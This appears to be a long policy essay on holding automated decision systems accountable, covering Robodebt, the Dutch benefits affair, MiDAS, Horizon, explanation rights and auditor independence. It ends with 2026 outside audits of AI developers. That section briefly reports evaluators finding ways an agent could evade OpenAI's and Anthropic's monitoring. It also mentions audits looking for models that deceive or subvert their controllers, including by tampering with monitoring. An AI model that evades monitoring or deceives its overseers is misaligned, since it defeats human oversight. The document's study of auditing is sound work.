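The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the federal judge's decision approving a new settlement.

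*Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) explains that only 7% of such mismatches had previously led to a debt, after staff had verified the person's actual earnings. Under the new scheme, the department reversed the burden of proof, and people had to disprove the debt. Some needed payslips from 2010, from employers that had closed or would not help. Many assumed that the agency must know what it was doing, and paid.

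People who appealed often won. Between 2016 and 2022, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in around 114, its president reported in a speech (Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). The 431 decisions amount to about one successful challenge for every thousand people affected. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its rulings, so people who received a demand could not find out that others had successfully challenged theirs. Carney, a law professor, ruled as a tribunal member in March 2017 that averaging could not establish a debt.

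The department did not appeal such rulings, but it kept using averaging for everyone else. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that usually published its decisions. According to Kyrou, an internal recommendation in May 2018 was not to appeal, because doing so would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

The Commonwealth Ombudsman also failed to stop the scheme. After an investigation, the Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that it was operating within the law. Carney criticized the Ombudsman for not pressing the legal question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the investigation. The Ombudsman did receive legal advice, held by the government since 2014, that averaging might not comply with the law, but it came with a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied.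 An ombudsman who relies on an agency's account of its own papers has the same problem as an auditor who relies on logs that the audited party can alter.

Affected people and journalists had made the scheme a public controversy by the end of 2016, but it took test cases by Victoria Legal Aid to end averaging. When the first applicant sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for a judge to decide. The government conceded the second case in November 2019. The new settlement provides up to A$475 million in compensation, and Beach expects the last individually assessed claims to be paid in July 2028. SBS puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to include the cancelled debts that nobody had owed.

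Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing and must publish rulings that involve significant conclusions of law. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou believed these powers and duties would have led it to act by March 2017, but acknowledged the department could still have avoided a ruling from the tribunal's senior panel. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider publishing the algorithms behind automated decisions and giving a public body the power to audit them.

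### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay childcare benefits (DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024)). Under its harshest rule, "all or nothing", the office could reclaim a parent's full €8,000 benefit if they had failed to pay €200 of their own share of the childcare costs.

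Software had a smaller role than in Robodebt. A self-learning model chose which applications looked suspicious, and staff then examined them and made the decisions. In testimony reported by NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), a witness insisted, "They were not automated decisions." The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) reports that one of the model's indicators was Dutch citizenship, which the data protection authority found discriminatory.

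The tax office also had a financial reason to find errors. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, but had to recover that money every year by reducing the benefits it judged incorrect.

Parents who objected received very little information about what they had done wrong. Unlike the Australian department, the tax office wanted its method tested in court, and the courts upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A ruling against one parent therefore became a precedent against later parents.

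The National Ombudsman had published warnings about the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010. In 2017 the Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the office had stopped, but the responsible minister treated this as an isolated case and did not begin to doubt that until March 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing the matter, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed parliament, the government and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns persisted.

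Compensation has also been slow. More than 69,000 people asked the government to review their cases, and it had finished nearly all the reviews by the end of 2025. But more than 20,000 had also claimed additional damages by June 2026, and one way of assessing those claims would have taken another ten to twenty years, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The ministry also disputes a newspaper's claim that at least 20,000 parents received compensation wrongly. The ministry's mailing records show that the tax office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. The poor records that made it hard for innocent parents to clear themselves now also make it hard to identify who was harmed.

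### MiDAS and Horizon

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system compared claims with employers' records, and in some cases spread a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find fraud automatically. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

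The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people by the time it stopped these automatic findings in 2015. It later reviewed its decisions and found that 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff had taken some part, but 44% of those roughly 22,600 findings were still wrong.

Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal deadline had passed. Those who saw the notice in time often could not tell what they were accused of. A law school clinic, other lawyers and a union exposed the pattern. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that victims could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

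The UK Post Office used figures from its accounting system, Horizon, as evidence against people who complained about the system. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu and introduced from 1999, sometimes showed shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover these shortfalls with their own money. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office. By 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, including many who were never prosecuted.

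English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided that evidence. For years the Post Office denied that Fujitsu's engineers could alter branch accounts remotely, although they could. Its helpline staff told callers that nobody else had reported such problems, so each sub-postmaster seemed to be an isolated case.

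Alan Bates, who lost his branch in 2003 after disputing its figures, organized the victims. *Computer Weekly* published several of their stories in 2009. In 2019, in a case brought by Bates and 554 others, a judge found that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. The court case depended partly on contract law, which also applies to private companies.

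### Rights to an explanation and to human review

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies as well as public bodies, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. They don't first have to prove that the decision was wrong. The law allows exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually ask for human review and contest the result.

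In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain the score.

The court then defined what people may learn about such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of which of her data the check had used and how. A formula alone was not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrets must give the disputed information to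 a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A language model's deployer could show the effect of different data by rerunning the saved case with altered facts.

Both rulings interpret the existing GDPR, so people can already rely on them, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article on automated decisions. Britain has loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can obtain human review and contest them.

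The GDPR's rule on automated decisions might not have helped the Dutch parents, because staff examined the files that the model selected. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases, in which both people and an AI system contribute to a decision. When a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person has a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding on public benefits and assessing people's credit. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. Article 86 is in another chapter but depends on that definition, so it would be unclear whether the article applied during a postponement.

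Which of these protections a person has depends heavily on who runs the system.

| Protection | Public bodies | Private deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review and constitutional rights to a fair hearing | Yes | Seldom, and mainly when they exercise public power |
| Investigation by an ombudsman | In most democracies | Only in some industries, such as UK financial services |
| GDPR rights to information and human review | Yes | Yes |
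| Explanation under the AI Act | For listed high-risk uses | For listed high-risk uses |
| Specific reasons for refusing credit, under US federal law | Yes, if they lend | Yes |
| Reasons and a waiting period for losing bidders, under EU law | For large contracts | Generally no, though some utilities are covered |

A supplier rejected by the purchasing system could fall outside nearly all of these rules. The GDPR protects individuals, so a company cannot use it, though a sole trader might. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include purchasing. EU rules for losing bidders apply to contracts worth well over €100,000, but the system's average order is $2,000. The duty to give reasons may sometimes apply to a public body, but a private company using the same software would usually owe a rejected supplier no explanation. A body that wants suppliers to report faults therefore has to give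 them a way to do so in its own purchasing rules. If a contractor runs the system, the body should also require this in the contract.

### Harms that nobody reports

Even a good complaints procedure would miss some of the purchasing system's most expensive faults. If the system overpays by 1%, the public body loses $2 million a month. In a city of one million people, that is $2 per resident, too little for anyone to investigate even if they knew about it. The supplier that receives the extra money has no reason to complain. People seldom report errors in their own favour, so complaints about a benefits system will reveal underpayments far more often than overpayments.

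Other faults have no identifiable victim. If the system ignores a rule about buying less polluting vehicles, the air gets slightly worse for everyone, but nobody can trace an illness to a particular purchase. Courts often require people to show that a decision affected them personally, so residents who suspect the fault may be unable to sue.

Some victims cannot tell what happened to them. A small firm that the system never invites to bid does not know it lost anything. A firm that bids and loses may assume its price was too high, when the system misread its delivery date. Officials therefore cannot treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the system is fair.

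An auditor can find overpayments and broken purchasing rules by checking random samples. To find qualified firms that the system never invited to bid, the auditor has to start from an outside list, such as a business register. The public body can also reveal some harms by telling each losing bidder the winning price and how the system recorded the bidder's own offer. The firm with the misread delivery date would then notice the mistake.

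When a complaint succeeds, the body should search the system's records for other decisions with the same fault. Carney's ruling of March 2017 concerned one person's debt, but its reasoning applied to every debt the department had calculated only by averaging. The department could have reviewed all those debts then and ended the practice more than two and a half years earlier than it did.

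## Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor

An auditor's independence consists of several separate protections, and if one is missing, the others can be nearly worthless. An ombudsman whom a department cannot dismiss may still depend on that department for evidence, as in the Robodebt investigation. In the purchasing example, the public body could exploit any missing protection.

| Protection | What the public body could do without it |
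|---|---|
| Appointment by someone else | Hire the auditor known for gentle reports |
| Secure pay | Cut the auditor's budget after a critical report |
| Secure tenure | Dismiss the auditor before the report is finished |
| Access | Withhold the logs, or hand over a summary |
| Choice of subject | Limit the audit to office supplies when the trouble is in consultancy contracts |
| Right to publish | Keep the report confidential |

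### Auditors who answer to a legislature

Britain took more than a century to give its public auditor most of these protections. In 1861 William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, had the House of Commons set up a Public Accounts Committee to examine how departments had spent the money Parliament voted them. Because members of parliament could not check the ledgers themselves, the Exchequer and Audit Departments Act 1866 made departments produce yearly accounts and created a Comptroller and Auditor General to audit them and report to the Commons. Ministers could not dismiss this official, because removal required a request from both Houses of Parliament. The official's salary also did not depend on a yearly vote.

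But the Treasury still controlled the number and pay of the auditor's staff, so a department under audit could limit how much auditing took place. The National Audit Act 1983 ended that by creating the National Audit Office, letting the Comptroller and Auditor General hire its staff, and having a commission of MPs examine its budget instead of the Treasury. The prime minister now needs the agreement of the committee's chair, by convention an opposition MP, to propose a new auditor. The auditor decides what to investigate, including whether a programme gives value for money, but may not question the merits of the policy. An auditor of the purchasing system with the same powers could report that a preference for local firms costs $3 million a year and helps few of them, but could not argue that the council was wrong to favour local firms.

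The United States created its General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) in 1921. The president appoints its head, the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, for a single fifteen-year term. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, either by impeachment or for a reason listed in law, such as neglect of duty.

This security limits what the office can do. In 1985 Congress gave the Comptroller General the power to set spending cuts that the president had to carry out. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), holding that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A federal auditor set up this way could publish a finding that an AI purchasing system overpays, but the executive branch would have to suspend the system. That loss is partly offset, because an auditor that suspended and restarted the system would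 later have to audit its own decisions.

A right of access is also of little use if the auditor cannot enforce it. In 2002 the Comptroller General sued Vice President Dick Cheney to obtain the records of a group that had drawn up energy policy. A federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue, and his office did not appeal.

### Inspectors general and the power to dismiss

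Inspectors general work inside the departments they audit. Congress placed them there through the Inspector General Act of 1978, which a federal judge traced to the aftermath of Watergate, according to Law & Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025). They have a right to see their department's records, its head can seldom stop an audit, and their reports go to Congress. Their weak point is tenure, because the president may dismiss them. Congress at first required only an explanation, then added thirty days' notice in 2008 and detailed, case-specific reasons in 2022.

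President Trump ignored both requirements when he dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025. A two-sentence email cited "changing priorities", and the departments cut off the inspectors' access to their devices, networks and buildings (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Storch v. Hegseth*). Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, reasoning that he could give notice and dismiss them again thirty days later (Government Executive, 2025). He had already nominated successors for four of the eight. The case was still open in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare their arguments for a final judgment.

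America First Legal, a conservative group, filed a brief on behalf of Eric Soskin, a former inspector general, arguing that presidents may remove appointed officials at will and that helping the plaintiffs would make executive officials less accountable. That concern is reasonable, because an inspector general can be lazy or biased, and somebody has to be able to remove one who is. But if a president can dismiss an auditor without giving reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was bad work or an unwelcome finding.

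The Supreme Court has since made many other officials easier to dismiss. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, it held that Congress could not stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, and that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. On the same day, the Court upheld the protections of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

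*Slaughter* did not settle how far lower-ranking officials are protected from dismissal. In July 2025 the government dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in an email that cited the president's constitutional powers. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Furman (2026) had to decide whether Congress may require a good reason, notice and a hearing before the government dismisses such employees. Millions of other civil servants have the same protections. According to *Judge* (Wagner, 2026), he ruled that these dismissals violated the separation of powers and civil service law. If higher courts agree, an inspector general's staff could be harder to dismiss than the inspector general.

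For a federal agency that uses AI, these rulings make a secure term an unreliable protection for an auditor inside the executive branch. Procedural rules look safer, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to prescribe general procedures for agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress could probably still require an agency to publish every audit of its AI systems by a fixed date, even if the auditor had been replaced. *Slaughter* interprets only the federal Constitution, so a state or city can still give its auditor a secure term if its own law allows.

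### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Company auditors have a different weakness, which is that their income comes from the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for sixteen years. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron was using partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Carl Bass, who advised Andersen's auditors on accounting rules, objected to some of this. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

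Enron went bankrupt that December, shortly after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business. Andersen as a whole had far more to lose than Enron's fees, but the Houston partners who ran the audit depended heavily on that one client. This weakens the argument, which economists often make, that an auditor's reputation keeps it honest.

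Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them.

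PCAOB inspectors call an audit deficient if the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), the share of inspected audits that were deficient rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*) and 8% in the 2025 inspections. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

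PCAOB (2026) found 8 of the 64 KPMG audits it inspected deficient, but points out that a deficient audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which gives the industry's view, adds that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. This is limited reassurance, because companies correct only the errors that somebody finds. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates do not describe audits in general.

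The fall to 8% may reflect better audits or more lenient inspections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that luck explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. At Ernst & Young, deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in a year (Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB's enforcement cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its penalties halved, though it finished most of the 37 before its chair was forced out that July (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

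The essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the board removed findings its staff had proposed, but calls this speculation. Audit firms see a draft of each report and can challenge it, and the law keeps those exchanges secret. The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton are evidence against a general softening, but would be consistent with favouritism towards the largest firms. Outsiders cannot tell from the published rates whether findings were removed. There would be the same doubt about an AI auditor's overseer if a government could replace the overseer's board and edit its findings in private.

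### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

Conflicts of interest are even worse when a company's own employees do the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new aircraft design in the United States, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. Boeing chose, paid and managed the employees who decided for the FAA whether parts of Boeing's designs met the rules. By November 2016, a few months before certifying the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

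The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. False sensor readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. US House investigators found that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure.

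Government engineers might also have missed the danger, since the FAA kept some of the work and had incomplete information about later changes to MCAS. But the agency had relied on Boeing employees with inside knowledge to report bad news about their employer. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer picks for this role and barred managers from interfering with them, but Boeing still pays the employees it picks.

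### The Gujarat experiment

These failures show that paid auditors can go wrong, but not whether choosing and paying them differently would help. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, with the same pollution regulator that later learned that extra inspections achieved little. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

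Plants could shop for a lenient auditor despite the scheme's strict formal safeguards. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At the price plants paid, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

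The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for new rules, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
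4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, where a reading attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that top quarter.

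Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution where the plant had not chosen it, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms replacing worse ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

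Plants also polluted less once auditors reported their pollution accurately. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

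Honest audits changed the plants' conduct only where a penalty was likely to follow. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

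Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But they argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay and do no more work if nobody repeated their readings. Plants could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and re-checks would achieve little if plants kept rewarding auditors with a reputation for leniency.

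### What each protection costs

The Gujarat results are the strongest evidence for barring the audited party from choosing or paying its auditor, and for re-checking audits. They give less support to a popular alternative, requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Three former SEC chairs urged Congress to adopt this requirement in 2002, but Congress declined. Gujarat already had such a rule, and its auditors still lied, perhaps because each new auditor also had to please the plant.

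Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits worth $7,300. In the purchasing example, nine full-time reviewers could check 3,000 orders a month. A second firm that re-checked a random 20% of those would need about two more reviewers. At $120,000 each, they would cost $240,000 a year, or 0.01% of what the system spends. Re-checking would also be easier than in Gujarat because a saved order stays the same, while pollution could change between visits. It would be less conclusive for consultancy contracts, on which honest reviewers disagree.

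Independent appointment does not guarantee enough auditors, though. Nearly all English councils let a central body appoint theirs, but audit firms were so short of staff that only 5 of 467 local bodies had an audit opinion for 2022–23 by the deadline. A fixed fee must be high enough to attract firms that can do the work. A central pool also needs protection from the government that runs it, as the cuts to the PCAOB's budget show.

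The evidence for secure tenure comes from cases such as the inspectors general, not from experiments. Secure tenure also makes a poor auditor hard to remove. A single long term limits that problem and means the auditor can't seek reappointment. A public body that hires a firm could sign a three-year contract that only the council can end early, not the officials who run the purchasing system.

Access to records is easier to secure if the body arranges it before buying the system, since a vendor has little reason to open its records after the sale. An auditor free to choose its subjects may pursue whatever makes headlines, which random samples partly offset. Publishing findings is safe enough after a short delay, but a veto over publication is unreasonable even if it goes unused, as Anthropic's did for METR's review of its risk report. None of these protections will help if the auditor's AI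 tools miss the same problems as the purchasing system.

### The case for hired auditors

Governments often hire private auditors, or rely on a company's own staff, because they cannot do the work themselves. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take back all the certification work it had delegated. Few city governments employ anyone who could test a language model for hidden flaws. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that credible AI audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, but is right that they require both kinds of skill.

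Familiarity also helps an auditor. One who has spent two years with a company's systems knows where to look, while a new one drawn by lot each year would have to learn them from scratch. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may suit complicated work such as financial audits. They also think a few large firms with reputations to protect may do better than Gujarat's many small ones, but add, citing US experience, that this is not enough without regulation.

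None of this requires the audited party to choose its auditor. Gujarat's reformed audits used the same private firms as before and changed only who picked them, who paid them and who checked their work. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties and undergo independent quality review, and warns that a firm may not be objective if it helped design the controls it examines. The public body could pay the audit fee to a national audit office, which would appoint a qualified firm for three years and have another firm re-check part of the first firm's work.

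This arrangement is weakest where very few firms have the skills. If only two can test the purchasing system, and both hope to sell other services to its vendor, choosing between them by lot achieves little. The audit office would then have to ban such sales during the contract and for some time after, and pay enough to make up for the lost business. It should also train a small team of its own, which could rework a sample of the firms' findings and recognize a poor audit, though it could not replace the firms.

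## Outside audits of AI developers and deployers in 2026

In 2026 a few AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Organisations that deploy these companies' models face much lighter checks, although a fault in a purchasing system, for example, may come from how the deployer set it up rather than from the model.

### Four levels of assurance

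Brundage and colleagues tie each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to a length of time and a depth of access, because an auditor with two weeks and an API connection can't support the same conclusion as one who works on site.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
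| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals; training logs, records of computing power, interviews across the company | Negligence; policies that staff ignore; test results the company picked because they looked good | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
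| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams; short-notice inspections; tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

After three weeks of API access, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That auditor has relied largely on the company's account of what the system is. An AAL-2 auditor might report that it reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Those findings rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered directly.

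Brundage and colleagues wanted AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A company as large as Anthropic could easily afford any of these. The harder problems are finding enough qualified people and inventing methods that do not exist yet, such as a reliable way to prove what a company used its chips for.

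### Why the company and not only the model

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company mainly to avoid abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole by one part. For example, a developer may protect its public API well but leave the stored weights of its models exposed. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

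Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a similar gap. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for the next eleven months the filters did not run on chats with the company's contractors. An outsider who tested only the public product would have found the filters working.

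Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If an auditor can account for nearly all of a company's computing power, the company is unlikely to have conducted a large training run without disclosing it. If the company can't account for its computing power either, it may not fully understand its own activities. Examining governance helps auditors decide how far to trust everything else, since a safety document is less credible if its writer needed to reach a particular conclusion to keep a launch on schedule.

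### From remote tests to a desk in the building

Most outside evaluators have worked remotely. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September was AAL-1 at most. METR had API access for ten business days. According to METR (2026), it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

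In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company and can see far more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

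The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in shows how limited access and time restrict what an embedded team can do. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

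METR and Redwood Research had better conditions for a separate three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, and found several ways an agent could evade the monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this.

The heads of both companies promised in September to make such access a regular practice. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment and places to work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

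OpenAI followed in November. Under an agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo evaluators will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for attempts by models to subvert the people and systems that control them. They will examine training, evaluations and the models' internal use, within agreed limits on access.

Both arrangements leave the evaluators some freedom to publish. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, a right it considers essential. This right is useful even when the company withholds the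 evidence, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

In METR's largest published assessment of this kind, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR had raised the issue in the spring, when it objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report after that review.

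METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

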